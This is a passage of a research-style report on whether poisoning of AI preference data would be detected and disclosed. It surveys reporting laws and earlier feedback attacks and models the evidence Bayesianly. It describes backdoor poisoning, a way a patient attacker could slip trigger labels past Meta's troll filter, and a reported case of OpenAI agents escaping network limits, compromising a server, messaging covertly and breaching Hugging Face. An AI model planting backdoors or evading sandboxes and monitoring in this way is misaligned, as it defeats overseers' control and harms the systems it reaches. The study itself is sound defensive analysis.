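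In Microsoft's tests, researchers ran the scanner on open-source models before and after planting backdoors in them, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. If those were unaltered public releases, the tests were also a small search for backdoors in real models, though that was not their purpose. But the researchers had already classed those models as clean, so they would presumably have treated an alarm as a false positive unless they had investigated further.

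Outsiders have fewer options with commercial models. Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, so they can't use it on a model they can access only through its developer's online service. Kane and colleagues point out that some companies already let customers fine-tune their models without seeing the weights, and suggest adapting these services so that outside auditors could use the limited-parameter method.

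## Would a detected poisoning be made public?

A developer that finds poison in its preference data can delete the records and retrain the model without telling anyone. As of 7 October 2026, the main reporting laws for AI developers probably wouldn't require it to report the poisoning if nobody had been harmed. The public would find out only if the developer chose to disclose it or someone else who knew had a reason to.

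### Who would know, and what they would gain by speaking

The developer would usually know the most about a poisoning, but disclosing it would harm the developer immediately. Customers could sue or leave, especially those that had connected the model to their own systems. The developer might also struggle to say how far the damage went. If it announced that a contractor had poisoned one batch of preference records, people would ask about every other batch that contractor had handled.

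A developer would have some good reasons to keep a poisoning secret. Publishing the trigger while people still use the poisoned model would let anyone set off the backdoor, and explaining how the poisoned records got past the filters would help future attackers. But the developer could leave out those details and still announce that it had found a backdoor, which would at least warn other companies that buy data from the same supplier.

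A detected poisoning might also be hard to keep secret. The engineers who found it, the security staff who traced it, the lawyers and some people at the supplier would all know. If it is likely to come out anyway, the developer is better off disclosing it first.

A data supplier could discover poisoning before the developer does, for example by noticing that an annotator's rankings looked wrong. Its business depends on selling reliable data, so it may have even more to lose from publicity than the developer. If several developers had bought the same annotator's work, the supplier would have some reason to warn them before they found the problem themselves. It could do that privately, and its contracts might forbid either side from disclosing the problem.

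A model hub has a stronger reason to disclose tampering, because people who downloaded an altered dataset need to replace it, and a warning to thousands of users won't stay private. However, the hub may know only that someone changed the file. It usually can't tell which companies trained commercial models on it.

Outside researchers and security firms would be eager to announce a first case, but they don't have the developer's training records. If a researcher published a commercial model's strange responses, the developer could fix the behaviour and call it a bug, leaving the researcher with only a suspicion of poisoning. Auditors working for the developer might see the records but may not be free to publish them. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), outside evaluators who need commercially confidential information must first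 agree to protect it.

The attacker could prove that the poisoning happened by publishing the poisoned records together with the trigger. A spy wouldn't do this, though an activist might. A criminal could threaten to publish them unless the developer paid, and a developer that paid would then have the payment to hide as well.

### What the reporting laws require

Suppose a developer discovers that a contractor has flipped several hundred preference labels and planted a backdoor in a model that customers already use. Nobody has triggered the backdoor, and it has harmed no one. The developer is large enough for all of the following rules to apply.

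| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Would the example count? | Who would see the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Four events, including tampering with weights that "results in death or bodily injury" | 15 days from discovery | Almost certainly not | State officials; exempt from public records requests |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same four events | 72 hours from a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred | Almost certainly not | State officials; exempt from public records requests |
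| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious harm, or "a serious cybersecurity breach" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the event | Probably not | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| US securities rules, as adopted in 2023 | A cybersecurity incident that is "material" | Four business days from that judgement | Only if it would matter to investors | Anyone |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers of frontier models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It defines frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An unauthorised change to a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term refers to events that could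 kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. None of these outcomes has occurred in the example.

The remaining trigger, which requires no injury, applies when a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A backdoor doesn't seem to qualify before it activates, but it might once it has made an agent secretly disable its own monitoring.

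SB 53 is also an awkward fit for poisoned data because it deals mostly with weights. When a contractor flips labels, the developer itself changes the weights, in an authorised training run on data it believes is clean. A court might still call this an unauthorised modification, but that would matter only after someone had died or been injured. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from tampering, but the law doesn't list tampering with training data among the required topics.

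SB 53 would give some protection to an employee who objected to the developer's silence. It forbids retaliation against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report their concerns to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An unused backdoor may satisfy neither condition, and these provisions don't protect an employee who goes to a journalist.

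Even a reportable poisoning might not become public in any useful detail. California exempts developers' and employees' reports from its public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report annually to the legislature and the governor, but only with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is required to review only developers' reports. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That isn't much for a company with annual revenue of over $500 million, the act's threshold for a large developer.

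New York has copied most of this. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the same four triggers. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The reporting period starts once the developer has enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a long investigation wouldn't excuse a late report. This rule would be useful for poisoning, which can take a long time to prove, but the act doesn't cover poisoning that has injured nobody.

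New York could add to developers' duties, however. The act creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and Wiley Rein notes that the office can write rules with "additional reporting or publication requirements". A publication requirement would matter more, because reports that developers send to the office are otherwise exempt from disclosure. Repeat offenders also face higher penalties than in California, up to $3 million for each violation after the first.

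The EU's duty applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the code of practice is voluntary but that the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. Signatories agree, for example, to report a death within ten days and serious harm to someone's health or property within 15.

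In the example, the only trigger that might apply is "a serious cybersecurity breach", which has a five-day deadline. If the contractor had broken into the developer's systems to change the labels, the developer might have to report the break-in. But the deadline applies when the developer's model led to the breach, directly or indirectly, and in this case the break-in would have caused the backdoor in the model. A contractor who used a valid login may not have breached anything. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on serious incidents, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out that the guidance covers only a separate duty for high-risk AI systems.

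The code's term "near miss" describes the example better. It means that a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Developers don't have to report a near miss by itself, but when they report a serious incident, they have to include any related patterns they have noticed, such as near misses.

The code also commits developers that sign it to checking their training data for signs of tampering, as part of their protection against insiders, but they need not publish what they find. They may have to publish a summary of their safety report on a model, though the summary can be brief and leave out sensitive commercial information.

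The Commission has tried to make reporting less daunting by saying that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal comments that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. A developer that shares this doubt has a reason to interpret the reporting triggers narrowly.

Securities law is the exception because it requires public disclosure. Under rules the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a listed company must announce a cybersecurity incident if it is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Tampering with training data could count, because the definition of an incident covers damage to the integrity of a company's information as well as theft. But retraining one model would cost a company the size of Microsoft or Google very little, so it might reasonably decide that an unused backdoor wasn't material.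 A developer with no publicly traded securities wouldn't have to make the announcement.

### What OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed

No poisoning has been confirmed, so the best evidence of how AI companies handle disclosure comes from other security failures. The break-in that OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face in July 2026 is unusually well documented. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, also covers earlier warning signs.

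| Event | When it happened | When a company noticed | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents get around limits on internet access | By 26 May | Around 26 May, when an OpenAI team saw signs of it | 26 August, if not earlier |
| Agents take administrator control of an OpenAI software server | From 26 June | First alert on 27 June; OpenAI found the compromise on 5 July | 26 August, if not earlier |
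| Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI saw suspicious activity on 19 July and made the connection on 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face) and 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Agents get into accounts on four online services | July | During OpenAI's investigation | 28 July, without the services' names |

Hugging Face published its first account three days after the break-in ended, before it knew who was responsible. It had reason to hurry because its users might be at risk. It advised them to replace their access tokens as a precaution, reported the break-in to law enforcement, and brought in outside forensic specialists.

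OpenAI named its own models only one day after connecting them to the attack, but Hugging Face already had a log of the attack and investigators working on it, so OpenAI had little prospect of keeping its role secret. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI didn't realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face's announcement. The dates OpenAI later published agree with this.

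The earlier warnings took much longer to become public. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call team advised against stopping it as unnecessary. On 5 July, after a server running JFrog's software failed, responders found that someone had created an unauthorised user and installed plugins that could run commands. OpenAI took the server offline and told JFrog about the vulnerability the next day. It resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and within days the agents found another way out.

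Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone tried to hide these warnings. Staff treated them as technical problems, fixed what they had found and went back to work. The leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet know that the agents were using the server to pass messages to each other, or why that mattered. A data team might handle a batch of bad preference labels similarly, by removing the batch and dropping the contractor without ever asking whether the errors were deliberate. A poisoning could then stay private without anyone deciding to conceal it.

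The public also got a fuller account because more than one company had evidence. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that the first two descriptions of the attack differed. OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. Hugging Face then published a detailed timeline on 27 July that didn't name the software the agents had exploited to reach the internet, but OpenAI named it the next day.

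A third company, Modal Labs, said that OpenAI's agent had accessed its systems. According to Forlini, Hugging Face later clarified that the agent had used an unsecured endpoint belonging to one of Modal's customers and that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised. If Hugging Face and Modal had not spoken publicly, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of the incident.

This accident shows that even a company that publishes a great deal can take three months to disclose the first signs of a problem, though one accident is not enough to tell how AI companies usually behave.

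### When nobody outside has the evidence

Poisoned preference data might involve no outside victim. If the developer catches a contractor who flipped labels, the only logs may belong to the developer and its supplier, which depends on the developer for business. No other company would then know to expect a public account of the incident, or be able to point out gaps in it.

Whether a poisoning becomes public depends largely on what the backdoor does. If it makes an agent download and run a stranger's script, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, a customer's security logs could record the connection when someone triggers the backdoor. That customer could then go public, as Hugging Face did. If the backdoor makes a model slant its political answers or recommend slightly weaker code, customers have only the model's responses, which are poor evidence of sabotage. Until someone uses the trigger,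 customers may have no evidence of either kind of backdoor.

Developers sometimes publish embarrassing facts that nobody could have forced them to reveal, including faults in how they trained their models. OpenAI's August report, for example, disclosed that a team had noticed agents reaching the internet in May and that staff had let the evaluation continue after the June alert. Outsiders had little chance of discovering either fact. OpenAI also conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and said it wanted to share what it had learned with the rest of the industry.

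This makes a permanent cover-up less likely than one would expect from the reporting laws alone. But OpenAI was explaining an attack that had been public for nearly six weeks, and Forlini describes significant pressure on the company from security researchers, executives and others to say more. If the agents had never reached Hugging Face, OpenAI might not have published anything about what happened in May and June.

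Sabotage is also harder to disclose than an accident. A developer that explains a badly designed reward signal helps others avoid the mistake and gives attackers little, but one that explains how a contractor got poisoned data past its filters gives attackers a method. The developer may also have to accuse a supplier or worker on uncertain evidence, and the police may ask it to keep quiet while they investigate.

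A poisoning that the developer catches before release will probably stay private, or appear without much detail in a later research paper. It wouldn't count as a confirmed incident, because the poison never reached a production model. After release, a developer can replace a hosted model overnight, and users are used to such models changing without much explanation, so public disclosure could easily depend on whether an employee or a customer decides to talk. Disclosure seems fairly likely for an open model, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded and can protect those people only by telling them.

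## Attacks and accidents in systems that learn from feedback

People have interfered with systems that learn from users since long before ChatGPT. The older cases show who does this, how they get access and what they hope to gain. Accidents are also useful evidence, because faulty training records must pass many of the same checks as poisoned ones.

| Target | Who had access | Motive | How someone noticed | How long it took |
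|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail's spam filter, 2017–18 | Anyone with email accounts | Getting spam delivered | Probably the volume of false reports | Not public |
| Tay, 2016 | Any user of the chatbot | Amusement and provocation | The abuse appeared in public tweets | Hours |
| VirusTotal, listed under 2020 | Anyone who could upload a file | Unknown | McAfee saw an unusual surge in one kind of ransomware | Unknown |
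| BlenderBot 3, 2022 | Adults in the United States | Mostly testing or abusing the chatbot | Meta expected hostile users and screened for them | Screening was planned from the start |
| ByteDance research project, 2024 | An intern who could edit code | A grievance about resources | Not public | Up to about two months |

### Open channels and quick rewards

Gmail's filter learns partly from users' reports of whether a message is spam. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups tried to retrain the filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google, where he worked on preventing abuse, saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

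This is close to flipping preference labels. The spammers submitted false labels for emails without changing the emails themselves, hoping to shift the classifier's learned boundary between good and bad mail.

Spammers make money when more of their mail gets through, and they can check their progress by sending messages to their own accounts. Someone who submits false ratings to a chatbot may have to wait months for the next model, without knowing whether the developer used the ratings.

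Bursztein calls these campaigns attempts and doesn't say whether any of them worked. He recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply. Attackers can partly get around such limits by buying accounts and addresses on the busy black markets he describes. His other two defences are checks after training. The developer compares the new classifier with the old one on the same traffic, and releases the new one only if it correctly classifies a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages. Both checks should catch a filter that has started letting spam through, but not a narrow backdoor.

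People also abuse feedback systems over grudges, not just for money. In 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's ranking in Google's and Apple's app stores. The tactic didn't require a model to learn from the ratings.

Bursztein also describes how quickly attackers responded when the price of bitcoin passed $10,000 in late 2017. People rushed to mine it on Google's cloud service using free trials, stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts, and thousands watched video tutorials on how to do it. This somewhat supports the idea that people will attack AI agents once doing so is profitable. But poisoning an agent takes access to its training data and a good deal of patience, whereas mining needed only an account.

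A more recent target is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. A high ranking there is good publicity for a developer. The site's operators have also released some of the votes as preference data, so a false vote could end up in another company's training set.

Two studies from 2025 examined how easily someone could rig the ranking. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues correctly identified the model behind an anonymous answer more than 95% of the time. In a simulation, an attacker who could do this needed roughly a thousand votes to change the ranking noticeably. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues reduced the number to hundreds. Because every vote affects the ratings, their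 attacker could also help one model by voting in contests between its rivals.

Both teams used simulations or past votes, so their results show that rigging is feasible, not that anyone has rigged the live site. Rigged votes would also be fairly ineffective as poisoned training data. A model trained on them might pick up some of the favoured model's style, but it wouldn't learn a hidden trigger unless the attacker had also designed the prompts to teach one.

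The VirusTotal case is harder to interpret because nobody knows who did it or why. According to MITRE ATLAS, McAfee researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had uploaded many samples to VirusTotal, a malware-sharing service, within a short time. The samples had the same compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers found that someone had used a tool called metame to produce mutant versions of a single file.

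PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, which reproduces the steps of the ATLAS entry, adds that several antivirus vendors began classifying the mutants as ransomware even though most of the mutants wouldn't run. ATLAS treats this as poisoning of the vendors' training data. That's possible, but the vendors' existing software could also have recognised the mutants from code shared with the original, without any retraining.

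The uploader may have wanted to find out whether the mutants would escape detection, not to poison anything. Bursztein describes underground services that test malicious files against antivirus products for this purpose. The ATLAS entry cites no references and gives only a year, 2020, for the incident. AVID (2023), another database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats nearly the same text and credits the same McAfee team, so it isn't independent confirmation.

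### Did Twitter users train Tay?

It isn't clear that the public taught Tay its worst remarks, although Tay is the most famous example of a chatbot supposedly corrupted that way. Microsoft launched it on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and two messaging services, with the persona of a 19-year-old American woman. Within hours it was praising Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline that evening. The next day, as Ingram (2016) reported for Fortune, Microsoft explained: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate."

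This matches the ATLAS account, as reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, in which attackers used a "repeat after me" command to skew Tay's dataset towards racist language, and Tay then used that language unprompted with innocent users.

Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog whose author has worked in software development, published a timeline that casts doubt on this. A 4chan thread about Tay began at 11:00, and for several hours its members abused the chatbot more or less at random, to little effect. At about 16:50, someone discovered that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Instructions appeared on 4chan five minutes later. The author first claimed that the repeated phrases had entered Tay's language system and reappeared in later conversations, but then looked for examples, found none and withdrew the claim.

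If most of the offensive tweets were sentences the program repeated on command, the attack was more like prompt injection than data poisoning, because the program didn't learn anything from repeating them.

A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes two contradictory replies about Caitlyn Jenner from Microsoft's chatbot Tay, one admiring and one transphobic, and notes that nobody had asked Tay to repeat either. But Tay could have got such replies from the data Microsoft trained it on before launch. *TayAndYou*, a blog post that calls the chatbot "toxic before human contact", shows that one apparently witty reply duplicated a tweet from a month earlier. It argues that many of the worst tweets were near copies of old ones and that Tay may not have learned from its conversations at all. It doesn't identify Tay's training data, so its argument is partly guesswork.

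Finding an unusual phrase that users introduced on 23 March and that Tay later used, without prompting, with someone else would settle the matter. Microsoft's logs could show whether this happened. In its public apology, Microsoft blamed a "critical oversight for this specific attack", which fits either explanation. So it is uncertain whether the attack in either of the two ATLAS incidents classed as poisoning, Tay and VirusTotal, worked by changing what a model had learned.

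Chatbots can learn abuse from their users. The blog quotes an anonymous developer whose chatbot turned "casually racist" a day or two after launch. The developer checked the logs and traced the problem to one particularly hateful user. The chatbot gradually improved as it learned from other people, but months later it still sometimes said something racist. The story is uncorroborated, though it is a better example of poisoning than Tay because the developer could identify the source from the logs.

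About a week after the shutdown, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. According to Fortune (2016), it tweeted rapidly until its profile became private. Companies that train chatbots on user feedback today usually save it to train a later version, which gives them time to filter it. However, the delay may also make it much harder to trace a fault to particular votes.

### Hostile users, mostly honest feedback

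Meta later measured how many hostile users a public chatbot attracts and how useful their feedback is. In August 2022, it released BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot with 175 billion parameters. Users could give each response a thumbs up or down and say what was wrong with it. Meta said in its launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), that it had already developed algorithms to separate helpful responses from harmful examples.

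Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed about 228,000 conversations from the first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. By this measure, about 30% of participants were adversarial or toxic. The researchers admit that the threshold is fairly arbitrary, and it would count someone who was only testing the chatbot's limits as adversarial.

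But rude users didn't necessarily give false feedback. The researchers paid workers to judge a sample of the chatbot's messages and compared these judgements with the users' ratings.

| Messages from the chatbot | Judged good, ordinary conversations | Judged good, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Liked by the user | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| No feedback | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Marked inappropriate by the user | 44.0% | 50.0% |

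Even in adversarial conversations, messages that users liked were somewhat more likely to be good, and messages they complained about were much less likely to be. If these users had been systematically reversing their ratings, the opposite would have been true. Most of them probably wanted to see what the chatbot would say, and they found out during the conversation. Misleading its next version would have taken more effort and provided no amusement for months.

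Meta still filtered the feedback, using a method for finding trolls developed in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022). The developer splits the ratings into several parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses that model to predict the ratings in the part left out. The developer repeats this for each of the other parts, then discards everything from any user whose ratings disagree with the predictions too often.

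To test this and similar methods, Ju and colleagues simulated a classifier that learned from small groups of users, half of them trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The trolls raised its error rate from 4% to 31%. The most effective filter, which removed suspicious users and then any remaining suspicious examples, reduced the rate to 12%.

The same filter backfired against what the researchers called a "gaslight troll", who submits only subtly offensive messages and labels them all safe. These trolls raised the error rate to 21% without the filter and 28% with it. The experiments used only about 200 training messages each, so the exact rates wouldn't carry over to a commercial chatbot, but the weakness probably would. The filter relies on a model trained on everyone's ratings to recognise wrong ones, and such a model is most likely to misjudge subtle examples.

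The filter made only a small difference on the real feedback. A reward model trained on users' ratings agreed with paid workers 80.7% of the time before filtering and 82.0% afterwards. One trained on a smaller number of paid workers' ratings reached 88.8%. Meta combined both kinds of rating with existing safety data and used the resulting reward model to train BlenderBot 3x. Evaluators judged 94.4% of the new model's responses good, compared with 85.3% for the original. So a developer can collect feedback from a crowd that includes many hostile people and still improve its model.

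Imitating what users wrote worked less well. When Meta trained a smaller version of the chatbot to copy the human side of the conversations, its score on an automatic quality measure fell from 83.3% to 79.0%. A chatbot that learns from what people say to it, as Tay supposedly did, is easier to corrupt than one that learns only from their ratings.

None of this measures a coordinated attack. The BlenderBot users had little to gain from corrupting a free research project, and nothing in the data suggests any of them tried to plant a trigger.

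### A grievance inside ByteDance

The clearest recent example of an insider deliberately interfering with AI training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In 2024, the company said an intern had written and altered code to attack a research team's training jobs that June and July. It said the intern was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August and later sued for damages. The case became public in October after rumours spread online, and the company said some of those rumours greatly exaggerated the damage.

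ByteDance also said that the attack had not affected its commercial models. By its account, the sabotage disrupted training and wasted computing resources, and did not teach a model hidden behaviour. The case would therefore fail at least two conditions for a confirmed incident, because it involved neither alignment data nor a production model.

It does show that a grievance at work can be enough of a motive, which makes the anonymous story about data labellers in Grosse and colleagues' survey easier to believe. The intern also had the kind of access that most published attacks on preference data assume. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) are unusual in stating this assumption openly. In *The Alignment Illusion*, they poisoned preference data for image generators and described the attacker's access to the people who supply such data as a premise of their study, "not a verifiable fact".

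Sabotage that makes training jobs fail is also much easier to notice than a few hundred flipped labels. The failures would have given ByteDance's engineers a reason to investigate even if they had never considered an attack. If the intern had altered preference records instead, the jobs would have finished normally.

### Faulty data with no attacker

UltraFeedback is a public preference dataset in which GPT-4 rated several models' answers to about 64,000 prompts. In late 2023, Argilla, which made data-labelling software, found that some very bad answers had the highest possible overall score, 10, even though GPT-4's written critiques of them were harsh. An error in processing the ratings had turned scores of 1 into 10. Training on those scores would teach a model to prefer some of the worst answers in the dataset.

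The dataset had been public for about two months by then. Hugging Face had already used it to train Zephyr, a small chat model whose benchmark results were good for its size and did not reveal the problem. Argilla's staff found it by sorting the answers by score and reading the ones at the top, which they could do because the dataset was public. They could tell that the scores were wrong because the dataset still included critiques that contradicted them. An attacker who flipped labels would presumably not leave a written explanation of why the original label was right.

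A missing dataset can also lead to harmful behaviour. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic reported that early versions of the model were too willing to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt, the text a company uses to set up a model for its own product. Anthropic traced this at least partly to a fine-tuning dataset it had left out by mistake. Its testers found the behaviour before release, and the company then worked to correct it.

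The result is encouraging for pre-release testing, because the testers noticed the behaviour without knowing that any data was missing. But these versions often complied with harmful requests, which people commonly use to test new models. The training process evidently raised no alarm when a whole dataset was missing, so it probably wouldn't have raised one over a few hundred altered records.

OpenAI finished releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o to the public on 25 April 2025. Over the following days, users posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas and agreeing with almost anything they said. OpenAI began withdrawing that version on 28 April.

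In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the ratings may have made the problem worse even though the users meant no harm.

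Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's release checks included no specific test for flattery. Its other evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model and later called this the wrong decision.

This is the closest case so far to a confirmed incident. A faulty reward signal changed a production model's behaviour, and the developer's account provides evidence beyond the model's outputs. It falls short only because no one acted deliberately. The case is good evidence that ordinary users' ratings can affect a major commercial model, which the experiments with small models could only suggest. But the effect came from the combined ratings of a great many people with much the same preference, and a few attackers would have had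 far less influence.

### Faults that people could see

The attackers in these cases mostly used channels open to anyone, and most of those whose motives are known benefited quickly. Spammers wanted their next batch of mail delivered, and the users who attacked Tay had screenshots to share within minutes. The ByteDance intern had access that the public lacked, but could also expect to see results within days. A chatbot's preference data usually offers neither an open channel nor a quick reward, which is some evidence for the low-risk reading, at least for attackers less patient than a government.

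The accidents suggest that companies notice faults fairly quickly when ordinary use reveals them. Users complained about GPT-4o within days, even though it had passed OpenAI's evaluations. The model flattered people in normal conversations, so no one outside the company had to find a trigger or inspect the training data. The fault in UltraFeedback lasted longer, and someone found it by reading the data rather than by using a model trained on it.

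If GPT-4o had flattered only users who mentioned a particular obscure company, probably no one would have complained. But bad behaviour that arises by accident is unlikely to depend on a rare phrase, so the accidents that companies have caught are weak evidence of how they would deal with a backdoor.

The attacks on open feedback channels have the same limitation. Spammers needed the filter to let through a lot of mail, so they had to send many false reports, and the volume exposed them. An attacker who wanted to plant a rare trigger could rate almost everything honestly. Suppose one account rates 200 answers and lies about only the four that contain the trigger. A filter like Meta's measures how often a user disagrees with the model's predictions, and four lies would raise that rate by at most two percentage points. Honest users probably disagree with the predictions much more often than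 that, so the filter would be unlikely to flag this account. The attacker would need many such accounts to supply enough poisoned ratings, but each could look like a conscientious user.

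## How much can be inferred from no confirmed cases?

How reassuring the lack of a confirmed case is depends on how likely a real poisoning would have been to become public by now.

### When silence is evidence

If finding a poisoned model would make us more confident that attackers are at work, not finding one has to make us at least slightly less confident. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and rationality, gives the reason in an explanation quoted by the economics website Econlib. Our current belief in a hypothesis is a weighted average of what we would believe if we found some piece of evidence and what we would believe if we didn't. The common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore wrong if taken literally.

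Finding no evidence can lower the probability of a claim only slightly, though. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in a 2009 paper that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is reasonable if it means only that absence of evidence is usually weak evidence. His main example is fossils. If two species share an ancestor, intermediate forms must once have lived, but very few animals leave fossils, so failing to find an intermediate is only weak evidence against common ancestry.

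Sober measures the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Suppose the probability of seeing no confirmed cases is 90% if attackers have poisoned some models and 100% if they haven't. The ratio is then 0.9, so the absence of confirmed cases is only very weak evidence that no models have been poisoned.

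### The confirmation probability

A poisoning becomes a confirmed case only if someone detects it, establishes that it was deliberate and makes the evidence public. The confirmation probability, c, is the product of the chances of these steps:

c = P(detected) × P(attributed to a deliberate act, once detected) × P(disclosed, once attributed).

Each chance assumes that the previous step has already happened, so we can multiply them even though the steps affect one another.

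If N poisonings took place, and each independently had the same chance c of becoming a confirmed case, the chance of no confirmed case is

(1 − c)^N.

N counts only poisonings that changed the behaviour of a released model. It excludes failed attempts, such as when a contractor flips labels without effect or a developer discards the poisoned data before training. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore even weaker evidence about how often people try.

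Nobody has measured the chances of detection, attribution and disclosure for commercial models, so these numbers are illustrative. If the chances are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 respectively, then c, the chance that a poisoning is confirmed, is 0.1, and ten poisonings would leave no confirmed case 35% of the time.

To turn this into a change of belief, let p be our prior belief that ten poisonings took place, with the only alternative being that none did. After seeing no confirmed case, our belief should be

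p(1 − c)^N / [p(1 − c)^N + (1 − p)].

The formula assumes that nobody would confirm a poisoning that never happened. This assumption seems safe because the five conditions require records or an admission in addition to a model's strange answers.

| Confirmation probability c | Chance of no confirmed case after ten poisonings | Belief in ten poisonings, starting from 20% | Belief in ten poisonings, starting from 50% |
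|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 18% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 8% | 26% |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.7% | 3% |
| 0.8 | About 1 in 10 million | Almost zero | Almost zero |

If c were 0.8, the absence of confirmed cases would almost settle the question. But c can be that high only if the three chances average about 0.93, and even three chances of 0.8 give a c of only 0.51. A low c is much easier to reach. Chances of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2 give a c of 0.01, and none of them seems extreme for a subtle backdoor in a private dataset.

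The answer also depends on how many poisonings are suspected. With c at 0.1, the absence of confirmed cases lowers a 20% belief in ten poisonings to 8%, but a 20% belief in exactly one only to 18%. Someone worried about a single well-placed backdoor can reasonably be much less reassured by the empty record than someone worried about a wave of attacks.

### The rule of three

Doctors have a similar problem when a treatment hasn't yet harmed anyone and they want to know how dangerous it could be. In a medical journal in 1983, James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described a simple rule that if an event has not occurred in n independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its rate is at most about 3/n.

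Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, show where this comes from. If the event has a chance r of occurring in each case, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

where the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is good even for small samples. With 20 cases it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%.

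Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major blood vessel injury. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. They thought it was premature, or even irresponsible, for surgeons to recommend a procedure because one small series had no disasters.

A developer might not notice that a model has been poisoned. To allow for missed cases, we multiply the poisoning rate r by c, the chance that a poisoning is confirmed. With no confirmed cases among n models, the upper bound on r becomes 3/(nc). For 200 production models, the bound is 1.5% if every poisoning would be confirmed and 15% if only one in ten would be.

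If c is 0.01, the formula gives 150%. A rate cannot exceed 100%, so the record sets no upper limit on the poisoning rate. Even if attackers had poisoned all 200 models, there would be a 13% chance of no confirmed case.

Multiplying the upper bound on the rate by the number of models gives an upper bound of 3/c poisonings, regardless of how many models there are. If c is 0.1, the absence of confirmed cases is compatible with up to about 30 poisonings. Better detection or disclosure would lower this limit by raising c, but a more careful count of production models would not.

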